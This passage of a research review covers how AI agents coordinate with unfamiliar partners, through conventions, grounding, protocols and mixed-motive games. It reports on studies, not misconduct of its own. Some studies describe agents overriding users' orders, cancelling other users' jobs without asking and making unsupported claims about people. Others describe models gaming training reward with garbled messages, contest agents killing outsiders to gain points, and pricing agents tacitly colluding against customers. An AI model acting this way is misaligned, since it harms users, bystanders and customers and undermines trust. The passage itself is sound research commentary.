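The usual reply is that a language model has already learned what words mean to people, so an ordinary hint works from the first game and the model gains little from inventing another code. Many training programs, including those of Yuan and colleagues and of Nath and Krishnaswamy, also penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The driving study supports this reply, since human data and a similar penalty kept five separately trained drivers compatible.

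But such a penalty discourages strange language much more than it discourages arbitrary codes. Suppose a model originally says "let's start" and "let's begin" equally often. In Cat and Dog, two copies could learn to use the first for a cat and the second for a dog. Both phrases are ordinary, so a person reading the messages would notice nothing odd. The divergence from the original model is log 2, or about 0.69, per message. If the trainer subtracts 0.2 times the divergence from the score, the penalty is only 0.14 points. The code earns 10 points and showing the animal earns 5, so training would still favour the code.

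Pretraining doesn't settle such choices either. Hayler and colleagues' text agents had all learned from human writing, yet they gave the light opposite meanings. Self-play could easily turn such a slight preference into a fixed habit.

Small models can drift even in their ordinary use of language. During training, Jiang and colleagues' models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages. The researchers had GPT-5 check whether each message was natural and reasonable, withheld credit from those that weren't, and stopped training when there were too many of them. Without these measures, training easily failed. The garbled messages were probably a way of collecting undeserved reward rather than a code, since nothing indicates that the other copies understood them. But they show that pretraining alone didn't keep these models using language normally.

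However, Jiang and colleagues' trained model did well when talking to the version of itself from before training, so at least some of what it had learned didn't depend on a partner with the same training. In Yuan and colleagues' study, a model reasoned that its partner's hint about its only red card might mean it should play that card. A human player would read the hint the same way. Both results support the view that pretraining keeps conventions understandable, but only weakly, because neither experiment paired two separately trained models in a game where an arbitrary code would help.

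Yuan and colleagues could start by pairing two models they already have, one trained only on Hanabi and the other on all three games. A good score would still leave some doubt, because both models began as Qwen3-4B and may share slight preferences that training would strengthen in the same direction. A stricter experiment would take models from different companies, train each with copies of itself, and pair the models with each other before and after training. If their joint score fell while their self-play scores rose, the training would have created private conventions.

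## Establishing common ground through conversation

If the players in the two-lever game could talk, a message such as "I'll pull left" would let them coordinate without a focal point, a model of the other player or practice with varied partners. In Cat and Dog, Alice could tell Bob which animal she sees. But talking helps only if both partners understand the messages the same way, and strangers can't assume that they do.

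### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge that partners know they share. In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build it, a process called *grounding*. Suppose two assistants are arranging a call between one person in London and another in Paris. The London person's assistant proposes nine o'clock and the other accepts. They haven't yet agreed on a time, because each may mean nine in a different city. If the second assistant had replied "nine in London, so ten here?" and the first had confirmed, each would know the time and know that the other knew it too.

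Early research on ad hoc teamwork left out most of this problem. Grizou, Barrett and colleagues, in *Collaboration in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that in every earlier study the agent knew the task, each agent's role or the communication protocol in advance.

In *Communicating with Unknown Teammates*, Barrett, Agmon and colleagues (2014) gave all the agents a fixed message protocol. Their example is a group of robots carrying supplies after a disaster, along routes that differ in speed and safety. They model each route as an arm of a slot machine that pays 1 or 0. In every round, the agents first send messages and then each choose an arm. A message can report the sender's last result or its average result for one arm, or it can suggest an arm. Every agent understands all three kinds, but the ad hoc agent can't control how its partners use them. The cost of each message is deducted from the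 team's winnings.

Suppose the agent knows of an arm that yields 0.2 points more per pull than the one its seven partners prefer. With four rounds left, persuading all of them to switch would gain 7 × 4 × 0.2 = 5.6 points. If the message takes 2.25 points to send, it is worth sending when the chance of persuading them is above about 40%.

Barrett and colleagues proved that an agent can find an optimal or near-optimal plan in polynomial time if its partners pool what they know and follow one of two known kinds of rule. The result has limited practical use because, even when the partners' rule is known, the bound on the number of situations to consider is 6*n*⁴*R*¹³ for *n* partners and *R* rounds, or about 10¹⁷ with seven partners and ten rounds. In experiments they used an approximate planner instead. An agent using it did significantly better than both an agent that stayed silent and one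 that always reported its last result, and it stopped sending messages when the penalty for sending them became too high.

The planner helped much less with teams that students had written, because those teams quickly found the best arm by themselves. Barrett and colleagues then made the best arm give low rewards during the partners' first five rounds. The agent knew the arm's true value and could correct their false impression, so planning what to say now helped.

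### Half a maze each

Language models can communicate without a fixed list of messages, but they have to agree on what their messages mean. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on this with a maze task for two agents. The mazes were 6-by-6 grids, with walls in about 30% of the cells and an average shortest route of 7 to 9 steps. Each agent received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns of conversation to reach the goal, and they had to agree on each step before it counted. They received no instructions on how to describe the maze or write down a move.

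Another model read each conversation and extracted the agreed route. Since agents might count from 0 or 1, or from the top or the bottom, a program tried many ways of reading the coordinates and kept the most favourable. The score, called the weighted outcome, is:

weighted outcome = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route is 8 steps and the agents get stuck 2 steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75. If they end up 10 steps away, they score −0.25. Agents can therefore get a middling average while almost never reaching the goal. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini, for example, averaged 0.39 but reached it in only 1% of games.

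Davidson and colleagues tested each model alone with the full maze, then alone with both half-maps, and then with a copy of itself, where each copy had one half-map. The second condition shows whether a model can combine two partial maps on its own. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full maze, and about a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Almost all did even worse when they had to work with a copy, and these drops were largest for small models trained to imitate larger ones. Two copies of gpt-5-nano scored 0.38, for example, compared with 0.99 for two copies of gpt-5.

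The private conventions in earlier sections led agents to do well with their copies and badly with outsiders. In the maze, by contrast, even copies fail, because each has seen something different. In one game between two copies of grok-3, the first gave coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). They didn't notice at first, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order. But the cell that one agent called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other. The first agent could have prevented the confusion by saying that the row came first.

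Stronger models tended to take more care to establish common ground. In its opening message, OpenAI's o3 defined a coordinate system, described what it could see, gave its starting position and asked for the missing cells. The opening message from gpt-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. Across 53 pairings, Davidson and colleagues scored how far agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. This grounding score correlated at 0.69 with the weighted outcome. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead had an average outcome of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the rest, but planning ahead brought no benefit without grounding. The association between grounding and outcome held after adjusting for model strength, though it could still have other causes.

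Two features of the test probably made the drop larger. The instructions told agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which discourages partners from checking with each other. Solo players got the same warning but had nobody to check with. They could also review a complete route before submitting it, while a pair's steps took effect as soon as both agreed.

### Who speaks first

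In pairs of different models, the result often depended on which one opened the conversation.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger with its copy | Weaker with its copy | Mixed, stronger first | Mixed, weaker first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
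| o3 and gpt-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The last two pairs are exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short messages, which its copy could follow but the weaker model apparently could not.

The second speaker tends to imitate the first. For example, gpt-4.1-mini picked up o3's coordinates when o3 began. When gpt-4.1-mini began, o3 still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to put the whole map together and looked only for the next step. Adapting to a partner usually helps in ad hoc teamwork, but in this case o3, the stronger model, adopted a bad way of working.

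Mixed pairs also argued more than pairs of copies, whose odds of a dispute were 0.60 times as high. If mixed pairs argued in half their games, copies would argue in about 38% of theirs. The disputes were often useful. When gemini-2.5-flash wrongly rejected a move, grok-3-mini described the map again and asked it to confirm, and the Gemini model saw its mistake. But in another game, gemini-2.5-flash misread its own map and wrongly corrected gpt-4.1, which went along with the error.

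A mixed pair can outscore two copies of either model. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 and two copies of gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.76, but the two models together scored 0.86 when Gemini opened the game. The Claude pair scored lower partly because the copies sometimes kept confirming the previous move instead of proposing another. At other times they split up to explore separately, which the grading program could not follow.

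### Relay inference

Davidson and colleagues based a method on the effect of a conversation's opening. In *relay inference*, one model takes over a conversation from another. They imagine a developer whose agent must work with someone else's weak agent. The developer can afford a strong model for only part of the conversation and has to decide when to use it.

In one version, o3 started the game with a weaker model, and a second copy of the weaker model replaced o3 after the first 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns. In the other, two copies of the weaker model started and o3 replaced one of them later. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weaker models tested. The message settled how to write coordinates and what information to share, so the weaker models only had to follow those conventions. It couldn't have given away the route, because o3 had seen only half the maze.

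The longer the weaker models had been talking before o3 joined, the less o3 helped. By then they had established a way of working, and o3 tended to imitate it. They might also have already walked into a wall, which ends the game whatever o3 says afterwards.

### Newer models and other puzzles

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 32 puzzles and 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The puzzles include mazes, family trees and timetables, and each pair submits one final answer instead of committing to each step. On average, two copies of a model working together scored 28% lower than one copy with all the information. The weakest models lost about half their score, and the strongest lost the least.

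A single model given both partial views recovered 93% to 99% of its full score. Between 80% and 86% of the loss therefore came from working through a conversation, not from the difficulty of combining the information. The solo review step can't explain this loss, because removing it lowered gpt-4o-mini's score by only 0.006 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.046.

Sun and colleagues found four common faults in the failed conversations. Agents stated things neither had seen, didn't ask for information they lacked, answered before combining the two views, and accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. The researchers added an instruction against each fault, such as to name the source of every figure. Together, the instructions recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the loss. Similar instructions raised the success rate of GPT-4o pairs on four other puzzles from 60.5%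 to 70.5% in *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026).

Both studies gave the instructions to both agents, which amounts to prior coordination. A developer whose agent meets a stranger's agent can instruct only their own. The instructed agent could still name its sources, ask questions and check answers, but it couldn't make its partner do the same.

Speaking order mattered much less here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.73 whichever model began, and gpt-5 did slightly better when gpt-4.1-nano began (0.76 against 0.71). Sun and colleagues tested only three mixed pairs, but these results are a good reason not to assume that the stronger model should always open. A poor opening probably does more damage when every agreed step is final.

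Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026. Since gpt-5 already averaged 0.93 across Sun and colleagues' puzzles when paired with a copy of itself, newer models may lose little on tasks of this size. They may lose more on larger tasks, where two agents can't simply send each other everything they know.

### What to ask and what to tell

A question is most valuable when one agent knows what it needs and the other knows the answer. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent has an error code and the other has the manual. If the agent with the manual asks for the code, it can reply with the right entry. If it has to send a single message without asking, that message must cover every code its partner might have.

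*MASBench* (2026) tested a rule that the first message must be a question. In one test case, an agent without this rule gave a wrong answer before its partner had spoken. With the rule, it got the missing figures and answered correctly. This is only one case, and agents under the rule could still answer too early after the first message.

Sending more messages does not make up for failing to ask the right question. In *AgentWorld* (2026), GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, about 44 per task, and completed 36% of the main tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 52%. Sending few messages is not reliably better, since DeepSeek R1-70B sent the fewest and completed 20%. Some models may not start a conversation at all. When *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave 13 models a message board without telling them to use it, stronger models tended to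 post more, but Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus posted nothing. An agent that relies on such a partner to raise a problem may not hear about it before the task ends.

Agents that can send only short messages should often report how sure they are. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show why with a yes-or-no decision that depends on three clues. Alice holds the first and third clues, and Bob holds the second. How the third clue counts depends on the second. In one case the messages run as follows:

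| Speaker | Probability of "yes" | If agents name only their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | yes |
| Bob | 0.55 | yes |
| Alice | 0.45 | yes |

Alice can infer Bob's clue from his answer of 0.55, because the other possible clue would have made him say 0.85. She can then interpret her own third clue and switch to "no". If Bob says only "yes", she learns nothing, since he would have said it with either clue. In this example, agents that exchange only their choices end up with the wrong one a quarter of the time.

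This depends on *calibration*, meaning that when an agent says 0.7, it is right about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested language models on the split-maze task and found that the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than a choice of move alone. Correcting the probabilities helped every model tested, but learning the correction requires records of earlier conversations with known answers, which agents meeting for the first time don't have.

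### Descriptions that never get shorter

Partners can also build common ground as they talk. Psychologists study this with reference games, in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it among several. A person may begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and say only "the dinosaur" a few rounds later. The pair has then formed a temporary convention, called a *conceptual pact*.

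*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. Both played a game with 20 tangram pieces, geometric shapes with no obvious names. People found the right piece in 99.8% of rounds and the agents in 95.0%. Human pairs needed about five turns per correct guess at first and about two by the middle of the session, while the agents needed about two throughout.

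The agents were quick because they described everything at length, using about 59 words or word fragments per turn, compared with 7 for people. Where a person might say "the batman", an agent wrote "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Late in the session, the number of content words people used per round had fallen to about 30% of what it was at the start, while the agents' number was still about 90%.

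Partners' wording can also match because they are describing the same shapes. To check this, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by combining turns from two different games about the same shape at a similar stage. Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared with the partner were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

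The comparison is limited because the game did not penalize long messages and the researchers tested only one model. Agents' sessions also ended whenever an agent revealed the target piece's label, so each piece came up 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people already shortened their descriptions at the second mention, and the agents barely did.

Long descriptions are often the better choice for an agent that meets strangers, because they need no shared history. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) notes that the pacts people form about how to refer to things can slow down or confuse a new partner. When partners stayed together, however, the agents kept using the same long descriptions and made more mistakes in later rounds. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research got models to form conventions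 only when training rewarded both success and short messages. Training agents to save words could therefore also make them harder for outsiders to understand.

### Protocols as prior coordination

Developers can adopt a protocol to settle some of these matters before agents meet. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how a model connects to tools and data. The Agent2Agent Protocol standardises requests between agents. Both are written conventions, like those for Hanabi, and they help with partners who follow them.

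Communication protocols specify how agents find each other and format their messages, but not what the messages mean. Both copies of grok-3 could have sent valid messages and still confused rows with columns. A more detailed standard could require agents to give the row first, but the next task might depend on a time zone or a currency. Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation agents will meet.

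Their other objection is that nobody can force independent parties to comply. Complying takes engineering time and brings little benefit until others comply too. In the 3D soccer challenge, for example, only one entrant used the published message format, so it had nobody to exchange reports with. Rival standards divide users further. Once most agents use one format, though, a developer has reason to adopt it, because agents that don't use it will get no replies.

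That incentive does much more to make messages readable than to make them complete or accurate. An agent must write a readable message to get an answer, but it can leave out what it knows, overstate its skills or report a guess as a fact. Earlier standards had the same limit. In the 1990s, researchers designed languages such as KQML so that programs from different makers could communicate. FIPA, a later standard, was also intended to specify what messages meant, but it relied on agents being cooperative and truthful.

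## When the partner's interests differ

An agent can safely assume its partners are being truthful only if they all have the same goal, because then nobody gains by misleading the others. Two assistants scheduling a meeting, for example, may share the goal of making it happen, but each aims for the time that suits its own user. In such a mixed-motive setting, an agent may do badly, or do well at its partner's expense.

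### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to go after a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them and earns each 4 points, while a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. A hare earns 3 points whatever the other hunter does. Both would prefer to share the stag, but going after it earns more on average than a hare only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same (0.75 × 4 = 3). Two cautious strangers may well both choose hares and each earn one point less than they could have. They have failed to coordinate, but neither has taken advantage of the other. Even when one hunter goes after the stag alone and gets nothing, the other doesn't benefit, since a hare earns 3 points either way.

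The prisoner's dilemma adds a reason to betray a willing partner. The agent's score comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores more by defecting whatever its partner does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. If only one defects, it exploits the other, scoring 5 while the cooperator scores 0. Compared with mutual cooperation, the defector's score rises from 3 to 5, but the pair's total falls from 6 to 5. A high score can therefore mean that the other player did very badly, whereas when partners share a reward, it means that both did well.

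### Visitors and residents

Melting Pot, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), is a collection of small video-game worlds, most of them mixed-motive, for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each test combines a *substrate* (the map, objects and rules) with a *background population* (the other agents). The agents under test can practise in the substrate without limit, but never with the background population. Changing the population creates a new test in the same substrate, so tests are easy to produce. The first version had about 85 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 250.

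Melting Pot tests agents both in the minority and in the majority, because a maker of self-driving cars, for example, doesn't know whether its cars will be a few among many other drivers or most of the traffic. In a *visitor* test, the agents under test are in the minority and usually have to fit in with the majority's habits. In a *resident* test, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few strangers join, some of whom may be free riders.

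One visitor test takes place in a field of 348 berry plants in three colours, shared by sixteen players who can replant them. A berry earns a player 2 points if it is their favourite colour and 1 point otherwise. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. That probability is 0.00058 when there are 116 plants of each colour, and three times as high, 0.00174, when all 348 are the same colour. Everyone therefore gains from a field of one colour, but the players disagree about which colour.

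In this test, four visitors who prefer red join twelve players who plant green. If the visitors give in and plant green too, each berry they eat earns them 1 point. In an evenly mixed field, berries eaten at random would average 1.33 points but ripen only a third as fast. Giving in therefore earns the visitors more than twice as much as a mixed field would, although they would have done even better in a red field.

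Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the background population. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total reward of all players would not work in every game, because it is always zero in purely competitive ones. They also suggest checking how the background population fares, as do Leibo and colleagues.

### What won the Melting Pot contest

In 2023 the organisers ran a contest on four of these worlds. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as finding agents that achieve their goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". But the organisers ranked the teams only by the main score, which measures how well agents achieve their goals, not whether they promote social welfare.

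Twenty-three teams reached the final, which consisted of 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier reinforcement learning results. The winning agents followed hand-written rules instead of learned ones. Their designers wrote a separate set for each of the four worlds, including rules for telling the team's own agents from strangers, and refined them by watching the agents play.

High-scoring teams often left the background population badly off, especially when they had written their agents' rules by hand. In one recorded game, players earned rewards from territory they claimed. Two agents from the same team killed the only outsider, then divided the territory peacefully. If the territory is worth 300 points, three players sharing it equally get 100 each. After the killing, the two survivors get 150 each, so the team's contest score rises by half although the total is still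 300.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later tried to separate cooperation from general competence. They treated the labels that the organisers had given each scenario, such as "reciprocity" or "convention following", as demands on the agents. They kept seven labels and estimated how well each entry coped with each demand. Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven numbers, one per label. If the scenario makes the demand, the number is the entry's ability to meet it. Otherwise it is the entry's "base chance", its usual level of success when nothing special is required. For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6 should score 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario with no demands and 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = 0.44 in one that requires only reciprocity.

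The top entries had the highest base chances, so they did best in scenarios that required no cooperation. Some lower-ranked entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperating brought little benefit.

The estimates are rough, because some of the demands appeared in only a few scenarios and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly. An agent could also have a high base chance just because it was good at navigating and collecting rewards. Robot soccer had the same difficulty separating skill from teamwork. Here, mixed motives made the problem worse, because an agent could also raise its score by harming the strangers it was supposed to cooperate with.

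### The Concordia contest

The successor contest in 2024 used language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe its results. Concordia is a simulator in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, the Game Master, decides what happens. The contest had five kinds of scenario:

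| Scenario | What the agents do | Where their interests differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends choose a pub for the evening, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Buyers want a lower price than sellers |
| Labour action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | Anyone who keeps working earns a wage and still benefits from the strike |
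| State formation | Two villages negotiate a defence against raiders | Each would like the other to contribute more |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Breaking a promise can pay |

All 25 teams in the final had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which kept richer teams from winning by buying a better one. The teams wrote only the software around it, which decided what the model remembered and what questions it had to answer before acting. The organisers tested the agents in 14 held-out scenarios, with partners the teams had not seen. The scenarios were new versions of the same five situations, with different places, times and numbers of players, so they tested fairly modest generalisation.

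The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five clearly beat the organisers' simple "rational agent". Results varied widely by scenario, and the average in one was close to 0.9.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to need. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where an agent had to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow a convention or discourage antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline, while the lowest scorers were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. With eight labels and only 14 scenarios, however, it is hard to tell which of the required abilities explains a low score.

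The ranking also depended on the partners. The agent MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities, came first in the held-out scenarios by Elo rating, a measure based on wins and losses. When the five leading agents and the baseline then played each other, MegaMind came last of the six by Elo rating and fourth on three other measures. The winner of this round had come fourth in the held-out scenarios. Its designer had told it to look for common ground among the other players while still considering its own expected profit.

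Several teams said that their agents did much better on the practice scenarios than in the final. Smith and colleagues therefore suspect that the low scores partly reflect overfitting to those scenarios rather than a limit on what language models can do. Gemma 2 also handicapped the agents. It sometimes produced irrelevant text, and teams often found that their agents' actions didn't match what they said. The model was small even by 2024 standards, so the score of 0.426 doesn't indicate how well a leading model of late 2026 would do.

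### Deciding whether to cooperate at all

Players in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma always have something to gain from cooperating, but an agent that meets a stranger may not. For example, sharing a taxi makes sense if two people are going the same way, but not if they are going in opposite directions.

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, built the choice between cooperating and acting alone into two standard games for ad hoc teamwork. In the simpler one, two agents move around a grid. If both go to the same corner, each agent that wants that corner gets 1 point. An agent that goes to the centre alone gets 0.2 points. An agent can't leave once it has arrived, so it should head for a corner it wants only if the chance that its partner will join it there is above 0.2.

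An agent can go wrong here by cooperating too much or too little. It may wait in a corner for a partner that has no reason to come, or settle for the centre when the partner would have joined it in a corner. When the two agents wanted entirely different corners, the centre was the only sensible choice, but an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) went there less than 30% of the time.

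In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, a network first learns from recordings how to reach each kind of goal, and reinforcement learning then teaches the agent which goal to choose. In the harder game, where agents collect fruit and some fruit takes two agents to pick, more than 90% of the goals that GRILL agents pursued were worthwhile. But they were still too reluctant to cooperate with partners who wanted the same fruit, and slightly more reluctant than agents trained by the older methods.

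Each agent also displayed a noisy signal of what it wanted. Training the GRILL agent to predict its partner's actions raised its score by 5.5% when this signal was fairly clear, by 95% when it was very noisy, and by 143% when there was no signal. An agent therefore gains most from modelling its partner when it can't see what the partner wants. The signals in this experiment were always honest, though, and a real partner with different interests may have reason to fake its signal.

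### One agent per user

People increasingly send their own agents to deal with a shared calendar, budget or codebase. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator agent that acts for everyone. It tested up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for the same resource but a sensible compromise was always possible.

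In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was 100 million, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. In another environment, four programmers each wanted a fix merged before a software release, but there wasn't enough time to test all the fixes. In a third, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving somebody else's routine visit. The table shows the average result as a percentage of the best possible result. The separate agents could message each other.

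| Environment | Model | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared AI budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Little of this loss came from agents competing for the resource. With the shared budget, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, agents that missed a deadline had often offered the patient a place on a waiting list or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents did 11.5 percentage points better there when they could not message each other but could still read shared notes about the patients.

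In a fourth environment, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip. One user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish or offering to pay more of the bill to make the trip cheaper for the others. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The requesting user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order could see it only 47% to 67% of the time. The final order honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when that agent could see it, compared with 19% to 36% when it couldn't.

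Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed games with a rule that nobody could place the order until they had read their messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed games succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made no difference.

Agents also committed real misconduct. In at least 65% of the games with separate assistants, an agent changed the order or booking against the user's request. A Claude model judged that an agent made an unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude games, but nobody checked that model's judgements against human ones.

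With the shared budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per game. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per game, and Opus 5 agents never did. Games in which this happened usually had a higher group total than other games of the same scenario, presumably because the agent had made room for more important work. The group total reveals when an agent benefits itself and leaves the group worse off, but not when it harms one user to benefit the rest.

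The experiments do not show how much of the loss is due to differing interests. The coordinator saw all the requests and could decide alone, so some of the gap comes from dividing information and decisions among agents, which also affects partners with a shared goal. A comparison with separate agents that all served the same user would have helped. The agents in a team also all ran on the same model, so they were more familiar to each other than strangers' agents might be.

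Better instructions removed much of the loss. In the clinic, the researchers told Opus 5's separate agents to book urgent patients on the same day, act on what other callers reported and finish the booking before ending the call. The agents then reached 95%, well above the coordinator. With the shared budget, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator after the researchers added a lead agent that ranked jobs by value. But agents that belong to strangers have nobody to appoint a lead or give them all the same instructions.

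### Are accommodating agents easy to exploit?

The methods in the earlier sections mostly train an agent to play a best response to whatever partner it meets. When interests differ, this can reward a stubborn partner. In the two-lever game where each player prefers a different lever, a match earns 2 points for the player who prefers that lever and 1 for the other. If the partner always pulls left, its favourite, the agent's best response is to pull left too and accept 1 point. A partner that knows this has no reason to switch. If many agents are this accommodating, developers have good reason to build stubborn ones, which then score nothing when paired with each other.

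An agent can remove a partner's temptation to be stubborn by sometimes refusing to go along. Taking turns between the levers would give each player an average of 1.5 points a round. If the agent goes along with a stubborn partner only 70% of the time, the partner averages 1.4 and would do better to take turns. By refusing, the agent loses an average of 0.3 points a round for as long as the partner holds out. This is worthwhile only if the partner can learn, or if its developer notices the lower scores and changes the partner.

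Leibo and colleagues found some evidence for the worry. They trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward and others to maximise their own. In the Melting Pot versions of the stag hunt and of the lever game above, two of the three kinds of group-minded agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but much worse with unfamiliar partners. These group-minded agents had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

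But the worry does not hold everywhere. In a world where berries don't grow unless somebody spends time cleaning a river, only group-minded agents learned to do better than chance. Agapiou and colleagues, using the revised agents and tests of 2022, found that group-minded agents did best in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Whether generosity benefits an agent evidently depends on who else is there, and both groups of researchers concluded that an agent has to adjust how generous it is to the circumstances.

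The usual reply is that an agent can be generous without being generous unconditionally. *Tit for tat* is the simplest such rule: cooperate in the first round, then do whatever the partner did last. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above, the scores are:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 50 |
| Tit for tat | Always defects | 9 | 14 |
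| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | 30 | 30 |

Tit for tat loses only the first round to a defector, and a partner that would earn 14 points by defecting and 30 by cooperating should cooperate.

If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. This matters particularly with unfamiliar partners, which may easily seem to defect when they are only following a different convention or haven't yet read a message. An agent should therefore forgive the occasional defection, but not so readily that a partner can profit from defecting now and then.

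An agent can also keep a record of how reliable a partner has been, as some robot soccer players did with their partners' reports of the ball. In the stag hunt, an agent needs to be more than 75% sure that its partner will cooperate before joining it. A partner that has kept nine promises out of ten is therefore probably worth joining, and one that has kept six is not. This is type inference with the partner's honesty as the type, but it is harder because a partner can behave well while little is at stake in order to cheat later.

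None of this helps in a single encounter, where an agent can't judge its partner by past behavior or retaliate later. Someone else has to change the payoffs. If breaking an agreement to cooperate carried a fine of more than 2 points, defecting on a cooperator would earn less than 3, and cooperating would be the better choice whatever the partner did. Two assistants that meet once to set a date usually have no such enforcement, so they depend on their users' reputations or on the stakes being low.

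### Coordination at other people's expense

Agents that cooperate easily can also harm people outside their group. Suppose two shops let software agents set their prices. Both shops earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means overcharging, so customers are better off if the agents fail to cooperate.

The remedies for exploitation make collusion worse. An agent that cuts its price only after its rival does is playing tit for tat, and the threat of retaliation keeps both prices high. Agents good at finding focal points might not need to communicate, since both could settle on the same round number. An investigator would then find no messages showing an agreement.

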